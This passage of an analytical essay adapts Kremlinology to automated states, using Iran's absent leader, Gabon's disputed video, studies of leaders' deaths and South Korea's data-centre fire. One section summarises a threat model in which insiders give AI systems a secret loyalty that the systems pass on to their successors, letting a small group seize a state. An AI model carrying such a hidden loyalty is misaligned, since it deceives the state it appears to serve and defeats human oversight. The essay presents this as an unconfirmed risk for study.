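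| Whether they work for the state or a supplier | Tenders, contracts, company announcements | Subcontractors may do the work, and sensitive contracts stay secret |
| Whether they can work without the system | Course outlines, examinations, emergency drills | Attendance does not prove ability |
| How long a return to manual work would take | Budgets for clerks, paper forms and regional offices | A reserve on paper may consist of people who have forgotten the work |

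Contracts and training are the easiest to trace, because companies and ministries both like to publicise them. It is hardest to find out who has the power to stop a system, and a government has good security reasons not to publish their names. Job notices are most useful when compared over several years. If a ministry used to advertise for grain inspectors and now advertises only for people to supervise automated agents, the inspectors' skills are probably disappearing, even if the headcount is steady.

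Open countries also publish less than an observer would like. The US Office of Personnel Management has an online database of departures and recruitment, but its *Workforce Changes* warns that some of the defence department's data for September 2026 are incomplete. In most autocracies an observer would have to rely on contracts, advertisements and boasts.

### A small circle around the ruler

Even with good measures, a small staff may mean either that the ruler has dismissed everyone he did not trust, which tightens his personal control, or that a few operators are governing in his name. Around 1730 the Yongzheng Emperor of China's Qing dynasty began handling military business through a few trusted men, partly to keep it away from the regular bureaucracy. These men increased his power, but the group grew into the Grand Council, which later handled most of the court's important business, and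 his successors could hardly have governed without it.

The best test is whether the ruler can replace the operators and keep the system running. If twenty people know how to change the grain system's targets, the president can dismiss any of them. If only two do, he depends on them too much to dismiss either easily. A ruler who wants control therefore needs operators who can replace one another, which usually means employing more of them than he would if he cared only about secrecy or cost. An observer can look for cases in which the ruler dismissed a chief operator and the system then followed the ruler's new instructions. If he complains about an operator for years and never removes her, insider rule is more likely, though he may also keep her because she is good at her job.

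AI risk researchers Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argued in 2025 that AI could make such insiders far more dangerous. A very small group might seize a state by using AI in place of soldiers and officials, who, as Kulveit and colleagues note, can refuse an order or stand aside.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe several ways this could happen. A head of state could replace officials with systems that obey him personally, even when he breaks the law. Leaders of an AI company or a government project could keep the most capable systems for themselves. Most important here, an insider could give a system a secret loyalty, so that it appears to serve the state while advancing the insider's interests. If AI systems later help build their successors, they might pass the loyalty on.

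The argument depends on AI systems that can replace soldiers and officials on a large scale, and on insiders who can secretly make those systems reliably loyal. This is a risk, with no confirmed cases. A government that buys from rival suppliers and lets independent experts examine its systems would be harder to capture. But autocrats have reasons to distrust outside inspectors, and a ruler who demands systems loyal only to himself has already removed the rule that would have forbidden loyalty to someone else.

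A system secretly loyal to an insider would defeat most of the staff measures. The ministry could have twenty named engineers, all on the state's payroll and able to change the grain system's targets, and their changes could work every day until a change threatened the insider. Dismissing the operators wouldn't remove the loyalty, because it would be in the model. The observer would do better to ask who gains from the systems' decisions. If decisions on grain, police appointments and building permits all favour the same security chief, and keep doing so after the president has objected, the security chief is more likely to be ruling than the software.

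The insider has a problem similar to the president's. Once he has used AI to replace the people who might have refused him, he has few people left to check whether the systems still obey him. If he died or changed his mind, but the systems went on favouring his old allies and nobody knew how to alter them, insider rule would have become system rule without any visible change in the staff.

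## Which Kremlinology signs still work

Late in 1955 an American analyst named Myron Rush noticed that Soviet newspapers had begun to capitalize Nikita Khrushchev's title, "First Secretary". They had earlier printed it in lower case, as they did for the many first secretaries who ran the party's lower branches. Stalin had died in March 1953, and his successors claimed to govern together. From the capitalization and some equally small clues, Rush concluded that Khrushchev was beating the others.

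Events bore him out. In June 1957 most members of the Presidium, as the Politburo was then called, tried to remove Khrushchev. The larger Central Committee backed him, and his main opponents lost their posts. The next year Khrushchev also became prime minister.

A capital letter could reveal so much because Soviet newspaper editors chose their words with great care. An editor who gave a leader the wrong title risked his job, and the leader's rivals read the same page. The party forbade open disagreement, so officials in the provinces studied the papers to learn whom to obey. Rush later called this kind of signalling "esoteric communication". The capital letter could appear only if someone wanted it and nobody who disliked it managed to stop it. A leader who claimed a rank he could not defend would also have warned his rivals.

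Software could remove most of this sign's value even if the struggle for power stayed the same. Suppose, with invented figures, that the capital letter in Khrushchev's title had a 50 per cent chance of appearing if he was winning and a 2 per cent chance if he was not. The capital would then be 25 times as likely if he was winning. If a program now edits the newspaper and capitalises titles 40 per cent of the time for reasons of style, the chances rise to 70 and 41 per cent, and the capital is only about 1.7 times as likely if he was winning.

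Before reusing an old sign, an observer should therefore ask what caused it and whether that cause still exists. The history below is about human rulers, so applying it to automated states is an inference.

### Rank, appointments and purges

On 28 June 1953 *Pravda* listed the Soviet leaders who had gone to the opera the night before. The list left out Lavrenty Beria, the security chief. His colleagues had arrested him on 26 June but did not announce it until 10 July, so a careful reader could have known for nearly two weeks that something was wrong.

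Ranked lists of leaders were informative because every leader wanted to be as high up as possible, and his rivals checked. Ministers in an automated state may compete for rank just as hard, so the order of names can still show which minister is rising. But it is weak evidence of whether any minister decides anything. An automated system doesn't need a place on the reviewing stand, so if one took over grain policy, the agriculture minister might stand in the same spot for ten years because nobody had a reason to displace him. A stable line-up may show only that the contest for power has moved elsewhere, or that the ruler is secure and nobody dares to compete.

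The line-up was never a good guide to technical staff. Sergei Korolev led the design of the rocket that put the first person in space, but the Soviet government kept his name secret until he died in 1966. The press called him the Chief Designer. An autocrat could hide his chief AI engineer in the same way.

Appointments were better evidence than rank because they created power as well as showing it. After 1953 Khrushchev put supporters in charge of many regional party organisations, and a large number of these chiefs sat on the Central Committee. Their votes helped to save him when the committee met in June 1957, so an observer could have estimated his support there by counting his appointments.

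Counting the posts held by a ruler's friends is a useful measure of his power only while the state needs the people in those posts. If software carries out the ruler's orders without a regional governor, the governor has less to offer or withhold. The ruler could fill every governorship with his friends and gain little, and an observer who counted them would overestimate his power. The posts to watch are those of the people who buy the software, write its instructions and approve changes to it.

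An observer would therefore learn more from a purge of engineers than from a purge of ministers. Engineers also leave for better pay, so arrests, travel bans and withdrawn security clearances are better evidence of a purge than departures alone. These signs don't show who ordered the purge, but the replacements' backgrounds may. Kremlinologists traced officials to the patrons they had worked under, and the same method would show whether the new engineers came from the ruler's own guard or from the security chief's old department. But if software ranks the candidates for promotion, a pattern in the appointments may reflect only the software's criteria.

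### Iran's unseen leader

Public appearances used to show that a leader was alive and give a rough idea of his health. Photographs were always less reliable. On 10 March 1953, five days after Stalin's death, *Pravda* printed a picture of him with Mao Zedong and Georgy Malenkov. Someone had made it by removing everybody else from a 1950 group photograph. It was worthless as a record of who had stood beside Stalin, but good evidence that somebody wanted Malenkov to look like the heir. But within days Malenkov had given up his post in the party secretariat. Observers can likewise read AI-generated pictures as evidence of what their publishers want people to believe.

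Iran has supplied many such pictures. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a strike killed the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, and wounded his son Mojtaba. On 8 March the Assembly of Experts, a body of senior clerics, chose Mojtaba to succeed him. The Supreme Leader commands the armed forces and has the last word on major policy. Mojtaba had always kept a low profile, and now he disappeared from public view.

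A television newsreader delivered Mojtaba Khamenei's first message on 12 March, according to NDTV's *Mojataba Khamenei's Cardboard Cutout Video Viral Amid His Public Absence*. Stephen N R, in *Iran's invisible leader*, counted about a dozen written statements by early June. A senior cleric read the latest one aloud at a ceremony where a portrait of Ali Khamenei sat on an empty chair.

The state meanwhile published portraits. *Estas dos fotos oficiales del ayatolá Mojtaba Jameneí están creadas con IA* (2026), from Spain's public broadcaster RTVE, examined two of them. One, the profile picture on Khamenei's social media accounts, was an altered photograph from a rally in Tehran in May 2019. The other came from the foreign ministry's website. Google's SynthID, a tool that checks for an invisible watermark in pictures from Google's image generators, identified both as AI-made. The government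 had published them without saying so. In July, CBC's *Fact check* (2026) found the same problem in later official pictures, as did Díaz-Merry's *La nueva foto oficial del líder supremo de Irán también está creada* (2026) in September.

A watermark shows that someone used a Google tool on the image, not that the man in it is dead or powerless. Khamenei reportedly had burns on his face, which would be reason enough to publish an older picture, and few real photographs of him existed. The posters were more revealing. Ynet's *'The AI leader'* describes a huge AI-generated banner in Tehran that shows Khamenei pointing the way for commanders of the Revolutionary Guards, the most powerful branch of Iran's armed forces. Whoever commissioned it wanted the public to see him as the Guards' commander, but a Tehran resident told CNN that people called him "the AI supreme leader".

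His opponents forged images too. A video that spread online in March appeared to show a crowd cheering a cardboard cutout of him, but Tereszcuk (2026), in *Fact Check*, found that the original recording showed a framed photograph. According to The Media Line's *The Cardboard Supreme Leader*, however, the organisers of one rally did put a life-size cardboard figure on the stage.

By then, analysts were telling CNN that the Guards held the real power and that Khamenei's appointment gave them political cover. American intelligence agencies disagreed, at least in part. In May, *Iran's injured supreme leader out of public view but still shaping strategy*, by Cohen, Bertrand and Sciutto for CNN, reported that the agencies believed he was playing a critical role in war strategy but could not visually confirm where he was. He reportedly used no electronic devices and dealt only with visitors and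 couriers, so the agencies relied on what they could pick up from people in contact with him. Some analysts suspected that officials were claiming access to him to borrow his authority.

CNN's sources disagreed. One said that Khamenei was fairly removed from decisions and that Guards officers and the speaker of parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, were essentially running daily business. Another said there was no sign that he regularly gave orders, but no proof that he did not. In March President Trump said he did not know whether Khamenei was alive, but in June he said Khamenei was "involved, absolutely". Secretary of State Marco Rubio also told senators in June that there were signs Khamenei was becoming more involved.

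Ali Khamenei's state funeral in July gave analysts something close to an old Soviet parade. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iran’s new leadership is younger, savvier, ruthless, and even more hard-line* (2026) made the comparison and quoted a former CIA officer, Norman Roule, who said many people would take the son's absence as a sign of weakness, incapacity or even death. The son's brothers came to the funeral prayers, as PBS's *Khamenei's other sons appear at his funeral in Iran* reports, but he did not.

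His absence was weaker evidence of incapacity than it seemed, because he had good reason to think that the United States or Israel might kill him if he appeared. If we guess that a healthy leader in his position would stay away 80 per cent of the time and an incapacitated one 98 per cent, his absence favours incapacity by only about 1.2 to 1.

Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said on 21 July that contact with the leader was increasing every day, but in early August he said it was very difficult (Reuters' *Iran's Pezeshkian recently met Supreme Leader Khamenei, state media says* (2026)). On 8 August the semi-official news agency Mehr released a 12-second video that, according to Gulf News' *Iran to release new images of Supreme Leader Mojtaba Khamenei*, shows Khamenei seated on a carpet, giving a religious lesson. Mehr did not say where or when it was filmed. An Iranian source said it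 probably dated from before he became leader, according to Standart's *Моджтаба Хаменей се появи. Първо ВИДЕО*.

An undated video can prove only that a man was alive when someone filmed him. The next day, a deputy head of the Basij, a volunteer force linked to the Guards, promised footage of Khamenei in the streets and with military commanders. State media also reported that Pezeshkian had met him in late July.

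Even a genuine new video would not have shown who was governing. The orders that officials attribute to Khamenei are more relevant evidence. In the summer he publicly expressed reservations about a memorandum with the United States but let it go ahead, citing his subordinates' assurances. A cautious ruler might do this, and The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that Khamenei's father also kept his distance from decisions that could go wrong. But hardliners might also have written the statement in his name.

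On 28 August a message on his Telegram account implied that officials should stop drawing attention to the country's economic troubles. ISW's *Iran Update, August 28, 2026* (2026) records that President Pezeshkian described those troubles at length in a broadcast shortly afterwards. This is only weak evidence of the open conflict of wishes that Dahl's test requires, because Pezeshkian may have recorded the address before he saw the message, and outsiders can't tell whose wishes the message expressed.

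The most important order came on 9 November, when Pezeshkian said the leader had told the government to end the state of "no war, no peace" with the United States. Berman points out in *Iranian president* that Pezeshkian is thought to want a deal and that it is unclear whether Khamenei is really giving orders. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group had already told CNN that attributing views to the absent leader protected Iran's negotiators from criticism at home. An order is more convincing when the person who reports it would have preferred a different one. Pezeshkian would have had no obvious reason to invent a ban on talks, for example.

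Perry (2026), in *Conversion therapy, fertility treatment in London and disputed succession*, quotes a former senior Iranian official who believes Khamenei can no longer write. The official says three officials drafted an early call for unity issued in the leader's name. Even if he is right, this would matter little unless Khamenei never saw the draft.

In late November, media close to the Guards released a video that supposedly showed the March meeting at which the Assembly of Experts chose Mojtaba Khamenei. Azarmehr (2026), in *Iran’s new proof that Mojtaba is alive falls flat again*, suspects that AI produced it, partly because three elderly clerics on the platform hardly move. This is weak evidence, since elderly clerics sometimes sit still. His stronger objection is that he counts only about 30 members in the picture, while official accounts put 59 at the meeting. Azarmehr opposes the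 regime, and he offers no real evidence for his claim that a six-man council governs in Khamenei's name.

By early December Khamenei had still not appeared in public, though he had issued a written message on 26 November. Pezeshkian had told CBS News in September that Khamenei was completely healthy and that one of their two meetings had lasted more than seven hours. ABP Live's *Who Controls Iran After Khamenei?* also summarises an April Reuters report in which people familiar with the leadership's discussions said Khamenei remained at the top while Guards commanders dominated wartime decisions.

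The American view and the claims about the Guards can therefore both be partly true. Khamenei may be setting the broad direction through couriers while others decide the rest, which would be ordinary delegation if he can still overrule them. Or a few insiders may be writing his approvals. Either arrangement is hard to see from outside because the constitution requires the leader to confirm the Supreme National Security Council's decisions before they take effect, so the paperwork will contain his confirmation whoever supplies it (Outlook India's *Who Runs Iran As Mojtaba Khamenei Continues To Rule From The Shadows?*).

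All of this concerns whether insiders may be ruling in the leader's place. No one has produced evidence that software decides Iranian policy, and a leader who avoids all electronics is unlikely to be controlled by it. AI has only made it easier to keep an absent leader in the public eye.

### Gabon's disputed video

In Gabon, people made the opposite error. President Ali Bongo fell ill in October 2018 during a visit to Saudi Arabia. Officials at first blamed severe fatigue, and the vice-president mentioned a stroke only in December. False rumours spread that Bongo was dead or that a double had replaced him.

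At the New Year the government released a video of him giving a short address. His eyes seemed fixed and one arm hardly moved, and some opponents called the video a deepfake, meaning that AI had generated or altered it. On 7 January 2019 soldiers seized the state radio station and said the address had increased their doubts about his ability to govern. Loyal forces ended the coup attempt within hours.

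Specialists who later examined the video found no evidence of forgery, and a stroke would explain how he looked. Bongo returned to Gabon, appeared in public later that year, and stayed in office until another coup removed him in August 2023. The new rulers then accused his wife and eldest son of using his weakness to run the country, which both of them denied. The people who called the video a fake seem to have been mistaken, but they may have had good reason to ask who was governing.

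In November 2018 Gabon's Constitutional Court had changed the constitution to let the vice-president chair a cabinet meeting while the president was temporarily unavailable. That change was better evidence than the video, because governments are reluctant to admit that the president cannot do part of his job. Iran's constitution provides for a temporary leadership council if the leader is incapacitated, but by mid-November 2026 the authorities had not announced that they were using it.

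An observer who remembers Iran's portraits may reject a genuine video, while one who remembers Gabon may accept a fake. A detection program offers limited help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 per cent of leaders' videos are fakes, and that the program flags 90 per cent of fakes and 10 per cent of genuine videos. Of 1,000 videos, it would flag 45 fakes and 95 genuine ones, so about two-thirds of its alarms would be false.

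How outsiders obtained the footage matters more than how it looks. Kidnappers used to photograph a hostage with the day's newspaper to show he was alive that morning, but software can now add the newspaper. A recording is more convincing if several people who don't answer to the government filmed the same event from different places. A meeting with a foreign doctor who already knew the leader would be better still. Either would also help an enemy find him, so a leader at war may have good reason to refuse both.

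### Wording when a machine is the editor

The capital letter in Khrushchev's title was a meaningful sign because editors were afraid of losing their jobs over a mistake and officials needed guidance from the newspaper. Automated administration weakens both causes. Software can replace those editors, and a provincial office that gets its instructions through software doesn't need to guess them from the front page.

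Kremlinologists also noticed silence, such as a missing statement on an important anniversary. It meant that somebody had decided not to issue one or that the leaders had failed to agree on it. Software can write a suitable message for every anniversary and send it on time, so regular messages no longer show that anyone is paying attention. Khamenei's written statements are similarly weak evidence, because his staff could have written them whether or not he was able to.

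Mistakes in official messages may become more useful signs than silences. If the president's office congratulates a general on an award ceremony that he cancelled the day before, probably nobody read the message before it went out. But a ruler can be careless about ceremonies and still watch the budget closely.

Fights over wording may also move from the leader's speeches to the system's standing instructions. A finance minister, for example, might fight over whether the instructions call cheap bread "a priority" or "the first priority", because "a priority" leaves the system more freedom. A dated series of leaked instructions could then be as useful to an observer as *Pravda* once was, since officials would again have a stake in the wording. Without leaks, the observer sees only the published text. Statistical methods can estimate how much of that text a machine wrote, but not who won the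 argument over the instructions.

### Buildings, electricity and keys

Concrete and electricity cost money whoever orders them, so construction is harder to fake than a speech. The published Soviet defence budget was mostly fiction, so American analysts relied instead on satellite photographs of missile silos, shipyards and factories. This method could mislead too. In 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimate of the share of Soviet output that went to defence, from 6–8 per cent to 11–13 per cent, because it had underestimated what the weapons it already knew about cost to produce.

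In an automated state, an observer would look at the data centres, the power lines that feed them and the troops who guard them. The guards are the most useful sign, because their commander controls who can enter the building and disconnect the machines. If the security ministry's troops replaced the ruler's own regiment at the main data centre in spring, the security chief would have gained that control, which is more useful than a better place at a parade. The change might also be a routine rotation, so the observer should check whether the ministry's troops took over other buildings at the same time.

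How a state rations electricity shows its priorities in the same way. If it keeps a data centre running while cutting power to the army's repair shops, it depends on that data centre or expects a lot from it. Shortages also make the older signs of rank harder to read. On 9 November Pezeshkian said he was moving to a smaller office to save energy, a move that would have looked like a demotion in Brezhnev's Moscow.

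Large buildings can still mislead an observer. A data centre may serve banks and video websites, or exist mainly to impress visitors. Training a large model takes a lot of computing power, but a finished model that drafts thirty decrees a day can run on a few machines in a cellar. It may also run in a supplier's data centre abroad, which satellite pictures of the capital would not show.

Access keys are closer to the source of control. An operator can set up a system to accept new instructions only if someone has signed them with the right cryptographic key, which is a long secret number. The operator can also divide the key into *n* shares and require any *t* of them for a signature. A ruler who holds *k* shares can then act alone if *k* ≥ *t*, and can block everyone else if *n* − *k* < *t*.

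Suppose a key is split into five shares and a change to the grain system needs three of them. A president with one share can neither order a change nor prevent one, even though a photograph of him receiving it might look impressive. With three shares he can do both. If a change needs four shares, a president with two can block it but needs help to make it. These rules matter only if the software enforces them and nobody has kept a secret copy of the key.

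Outsiders will rarely learn how many shares of a key each person holds. They may still find purchases of the secure devices that store keys, or notice that a certain colonel never flies on the same aircraft as two others. Using divided keys can also depend on physical equipment. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's addresses, uses divided keys for part of its security system, in ceremonies that outside witnesses are invited to watch. In February 2020 it had to postpone one because a lock on a safe would not open.

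A ruler may also deliberately give the keys to others so that no thief or relative can misuse them. The sign to look for is therefore who can change the list of keyholders. If the ruler replaces a keyholder and the new one's signature works, he still has real control over the system. If the keyholders choose their own successors, he is at most one keyholder among several.

### What visitors and defectors can know

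Visitors' accounts were valuable because the visitors had met the leader in person, but they were often wrong about how much power he held. A leader can deceive a guest or charm him, as Stalin seems to have done with Truman. A visitor to an automated state can still judge whether the ruler is awake, informed and able to follow an argument. But he can't see who or what chose the papers on the ruler's desk, and a capable system would prepare the ruler very well for the meeting.

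Visitors also depend on the people who let them in. In Iran, nearly all the testimony comes from officials who need Khamenei's authority for their own work, and some of it is second-hand. Azarmehr describes a cleric who assured an audience that Khamenei worked sixteen hours a day, a claim the cleric had heard from one of Khamenei's in-laws.

Defectors could reveal more, especially those with routine jobs. Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected in September 1945 with 109 documents that exposed a spy network. He was junior, but he had handled the messages. Today's equivalent would be an engineer who had kept a record of the system's settings and of who asked to change them. That engineer might know more about who rules than a minister who had dined with the president every week.

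There may be very few such people, however, and an outsider may find it hard to check what they say. An Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball told German intelligence that Saddam Hussein had mobile biological weapons laboratories. The United States used his story to justify the 2003 invasion, and he later admitted he had made it up. He was convincing partly because he knew the technical vocabulary. A defector who says that a machine rules his country would have an equally dramatic story to offer. Observers should give more weight to documents he could not easily have forged, and to predictions about the system's next decisions that later come true.

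The old signs differ in how much they would lose under automation.

| Sign | What happens to it | What it can still show | What could mislead an observer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Order of precedence | Loses most of its value | Which people are rising or falling | The contest may have moved to people or systems with no public rank |
| Appointments and purges | Changes its meaning | Whose allies buy, instruct and alter the systems | Engineers leave for ordinary reasons, and software may rank the candidates |
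| Appearances in recordings | Loses much of its value | What the publisher wants people to believe | False footage may pass as real, and real footage as false |
| Appearances before independent witnesses | Keeps its value | Whether the ruler is alive and able to think | A healthy ruler may not govern, and a hidden one may fear attack |
| Official wording | Changes its meaning | Who wins disputes over the system's instructions, if they leak | Templates and style settings can imitate political signals |
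| Budgets and construction | Keeps its value | What the state depends on and who guards it | Prestige projects, private customers, and small or foreign systems |
| Control of access keys | Gains value | Who can approve or block changes | Secret copies, and keyholders who follow someone else's orders |
| Visitors' testimony | Keeps part of its value | The ruler's health and grasp of affairs | Careful briefing, and hosts who choose the visitors |
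| Defectors' testimony | Changes its meaning | How the system works and who asks for changes | Invented stories that few outsiders can check |

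## When the ruler is absent or the system is down

Most of the signs that Kremlinologists used come from a state running normally, with the ruler and everything that serves him working together. An accident that removes one of them is the closest thing an observer has to an experiment. When the president has a stroke or a fire destroys the computers, outsiders can see what the state does without one or the other.

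A ruler's absences also help with the hard part of Dahl's measure of power, which is estimating what the state would do if the ruler did not try to influence it. A president who is unconscious in hospital isn't trying to influence the state, so its conduct in those weeks is some evidence.

### Two interruptions and four results

The test asks whether policy changes when the ruler is absent and whether it changes when the system fails.

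| | Policy stays the same when the system fails | Policy changes when the system fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Policy changes when the ruler is absent** | Ruler control, with the system as a minor tool | Ruler control, with the ruler governing through the system |
| **Policy stays the same when the ruler is absent** | Insider rule by people who can manage without the system, or officials carrying on by habit | System rule, or insider rule through the system |

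"Policy" here means which way disputed decisions go, such as whether poor districts get cheaper bread. If a ministry issues half as many permits after a fire, but to the same sort of people, it has slowed down without changing its policy.

Suppose the president in the bread example spends three months in a foreign clinic. If his ministers quarrel over the bread subsidy and nobody can settle the matter until he returns, he was probably the one making such decisions. If the grain system later fails and clerks carry on the same policy by telephone, the system was only a tool. If policy goes wrong both times, he may have been governing through the system, as a general commands through radios. A breakdown during an outage therefore doesn't prove that the system was in charge.

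If nothing changes when the president is absent or when the system is down, ministers may be governing without much help from either. They may also be repeating last year's decisions because nobody has told them to stop.

If policy stays the same when the president is absent but changes when the system is down, the system may be in charge. But the same pattern would appear if the security chief has been ruling by editing the system's settings. The absence of the operator who works for the security chief could help to distinguish the two. If the operator falls ill for two months and decisions stop favouring the chief's allies, insiders were probably in charge.

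### Leaders who died in office

A ruler's absence is a poor experiment if whatever caused it also changed policy. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office from illness or accident, since the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. Of the 1,108 leaders in their data, who governed 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, 105 died in office. They excluded 28 assassinations, because an assassin may be reacting to the state of the country. They excluded another 20 deaths because growth figures were missing or because two leaders of the same country had died close together, which left 57 deaths to study.

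For each death, they compared average economic growth in the five years before it with growth in the five years after, leaving out the year of the death itself. Growth varies anyway, so they measured each change against the variation that chance would produce:

J = (1/Z) Σ (POST − PRE)² ÷ (2σ²/T)

*Z* is the number of deaths, *PRE* and *POST* are average growth before and after each one, *σ* is the standard deviation of the country's annual growth, and *T* is the number of years in each average, here five. If *σ* is 6 percentage points, then 2σ²/T is 14.4, and the typical change due to chance is its square root, about 3.8 points. A country whose growth rises or falls by twice that amount after its leader dies adds 4 to the sum. Rises and falls count equally because growth should rise after a bad ruler dies and fall after a good one dies.

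If it makes no difference who leads, *J* should be about 1, but for all 57 deaths it was 1.31. Chance alone would produce a value that high about 6 per cent of the time. A second test, which ranked each change against other periods in the same country, put that probability under 2 per cent.

The effect came from autocracies. *J* was 1.62 for the 29 autocrats and 1.00, the value expected by chance, for the 22 democratic leaders. Jones and Olken estimated that an autocrat one standard deviation better than average raised growth by about 2.1 percentage points a year. They found an especially strong effect in the nine autocracies without political parties and could not detect one in the 15 with parties.

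Mozambique is one of their more dramatic cases. Under Samora Machel, who nationalised private land and fought an insurgency, the economy shrank by an average of 7.7 per cent a year. He died in a plane crash in 1986. His successor moved towards free markets and peace with the insurgents, and the economy grew by an average of 2.4 per cent a year. One such case could be a coincidence, so they studied 57 cases.

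A ruler's death is a better test than a holiday because it replaces one ruler's wishes with another's. If the new president wants the opposite of the old one on bread, housing and conscription, and none of the three policies changes, the successor looks like a figurehead. But Jones and Olken point out that their test detects no effect when successive leaders are alike, however powerful they are. Policies may therefore stay the same under an heir whom the old ruler picked and trained because the two want the same things.

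Growth also depends only loosely on any particular decision. Jones and Olken found that inflation changed after autocrats died, but found no persuasive evidence of changes in government spending, trade policy or armed conflict. So the death of a powerful autocrat can have little visible effect on the statistics. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer would see policy shift after 40 per cent of rulers' deaths if the ruler had been in control, and after 10 per cent if the system had been. Seeing a shift would then favour ruler control by 4 to 1, but seeing no shift would favour system control by only 1.5 to 1 (90 to 60).

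### Shuffling leaders' terms

Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, used all changes of leader, whatever caused them. They measured how much of the variation in a country's growth was associated with who was in office. Some of this association is bound to be luck, because a ruler who takes over at the start of a boom will seem to have caused it. To find out how much, they randomly shuffled the order of leaders' terms within each country, keeping each term the same length. If leaders make no difference, the shuffled terms should fit the growth figures as well as the real ones do.

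Suppose an economy grows by 1 per cent, 1 per cent and 4 per cent over three years, with one ruler for the first two years and another for the third. The rulers' real terms fit the growth figures perfectly, since growth never varies within a reign. If the computer puts the one-year ruler first, the longer reign covers years of 1 and 4 per cent and fits badly. This proves little, because there are only two possible orders and the real one would fit better half the time by luck. With hundreds of leaders, luck is a much less likely explanation for a better fit.

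In data from 1876 to 2010, the real terms accounted for 27.5 per cent of the variation in growth, and the shuffled terms for 24.4 per cent on average. The real terms fitted better than all but 3 of 1,000 shuffles. The gap between the two figures understates the effect of leaders, because a true effect also improves the fit of the shuffled terms, though by less. Berry and Fowler estimated from simulations that a gap of this size means leaders account for about 24 per cent of the variation within countries.

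They found some evidence of an effect in the 29 countries that were autocracies throughout (chance would produce a gap this large about 5 per cent of the time) and stronger evidence in the 89 that had switched between autocracy and democracy. They found little in the 35 that were always democracies, perhaps because democracies choose leaders of similar quality. Berry and Fowler, however, report that Easterly and Pennings found that growth varied at least as much from leader to leader in democracies as in autocracies.

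Berry and Fowler also warn that the upheaval of a handover can look like a leader's effect in Jones and Olken's method. Jones and Olken had partly dealt with this by repeating their test after delaying the start of the later period by one or two years, and the result for autocrats held.

An observer can learn little about one ruler from either method. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) estimated each leader's contribution to growth and found that few were statistically significant. In principle, an observer could shuffle a single country's rulers in the data from before and after it automated its government, to see whether their terms stopped mattering. But only about 5.5 per cent of the autocrats in Berry and Fowler's data left office in an average year, so the observer would wait about 18 years for each new ruler. *Looking for Leadership in Historical Context* (Smith and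 Gray, 2021) extended the method to pre-modern rulers, but historians have much longer records for them than any automated state could supply.

### Rumours about Suharto's health

Financial markets can react before a ruler dies. Fisman (2001), in *Estimating the Value of Political Connections*, studied six episodes between 1995 and 1997 when rumours about the health of Indonesia's president, Suharto, reached the Jakarta stock exchange. A Jakarta consulting firm had rated the country's 25 largest business groups from 1 to 5 by how far their profits depended on political connections. The companies of Suharto's children and old friends scored 5. Fisman compared the share prices of 79 firms in the rated groups.

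In all six episodes, the more dependent firms did worse. When Suharto went to Germany for a medical check in July 1996, firms lost about 0.95 percentage points more for each step up the scale, so the most dependent firms lost nearly 4 points more than the least dependent. TEPAV, a Turkish think tank, notes that shares in Bimantara Citra, a group linked to Suharto's children, fell by 10 per cent overnight.

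The gap between firms was wider when the rumour was more serious, which Fisman judged by how far the whole market fell. Investment bankers told him the market would probably drop 20 per cent if Suharto died suddenly. His model implies that the best-connected firms would then have lost about 23 percentage points more than the least connected. Fisman warns that a 20 per cent drop is far outside the range of the rumours he studied.

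The investors seem to have been right about the value of Suharto's favour. *Does Democratization Promote Competition* found that firms connected to him lost substantial market share after he resigned in 1998. But the share prices do not show that Suharto made the decisions that enriched those firms. If his children had been governing in his name, they would still have needed him alive and in office, so share prices would have fallen in the same way.

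An observer could compare how share prices react to rumours about the ruler and rumours about the system. Suppose shares in milling companies that profit from the grain system's decisions don't move on a rumour that the president is dying, but fall 10 per cent on a rumour that the ministry will replace the system. Investors would then seem to believe that the system matters more to the millers than the president does. They might be wrong, and many autocracies have no stock market free enough for the comparison.

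### The fire at Daejeon

No study of system failures is comparable to the studies of leaders' deaths, but there is one very large case. On 26 September 2025, a fire broke out at the South Korean government's data centre in Daejeon while lithium-ion batteries were being moved. Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure* reports that the fire disrupted postal deliveries, mobile identity cards, the public procurement system and the main website for government services. Officials' email stopped working, and the files on their shared drive, which had no backup, were lost.

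The government evidently did not know how many computer systems it depended on. It at first believed that 647 had stopped, and learned that the number was 709 only after it restored the internal system it used to manage the others, according to Asia Business Daily's *Number of Systems Affected by NIRS Fire Revised to 709*.

The fire completely destroyed 96 systems, including the network on which officials approved documents (Asia Business Daily's *Fifth-Floor Data Center at NIRS Destroyed by Fire, All Core Systems Halted* lists some of the others). In Asia Business Daily's *Fire at National Information Resources Service Paralyzes Systems*, officials said they were getting handwritten approvals, delivering documents by hand and rebuilding lost files from temporary copies on their own computers. Immigration officers typed in addresses that travellers could not enter themselves, according to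 the Ministry of Justice's *Korea's E-Arrival Card System Fully Operational* (2025). People applied for welfare benefits in person or by telephone or fax, and booked cremations by calling each crematorium.

Recovery took much longer than the government had expected. Three days after the fire, it said it would need up to a month to recover the 96 worst-hit systems (Lee, 2025, *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected*). By the thirteenth day, it had restored 167 systems (Asia Business Daily, 2025, *Government Network Restoration Rate at 25.8%... 167 Systems Recovered*). By the fiftieth day, it had restored all 696 systems it was repairing at Daejeon, but 13 remained to be restored at a second centre in Daegu (Asia Business Daily, *Full Restoration of National Information Resources Daejeon Center Systems Completed*). The last system came back after 95 days.

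The fire shows that the South Korean state depended heavily on its computers, but it is not evidence that the computers governed it. A long power cut would have stopped many of the same offices, even though power stations don't make policy. Paralysis is about equally likely under ruler control, insider rule and system rule, so the likelihood ratio between any two of them is close to 1.

The people who kept things going during a stoppage are more informative than the stoppage itself, because they could still decide what to do. That ability may be fading. Seoul's city government has written a manual for working on paper, but it told The Korea Times (2026) that many recently hired officials had little or no experience of paper-based work, which would slow any return to it.

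### Decisions that go another way

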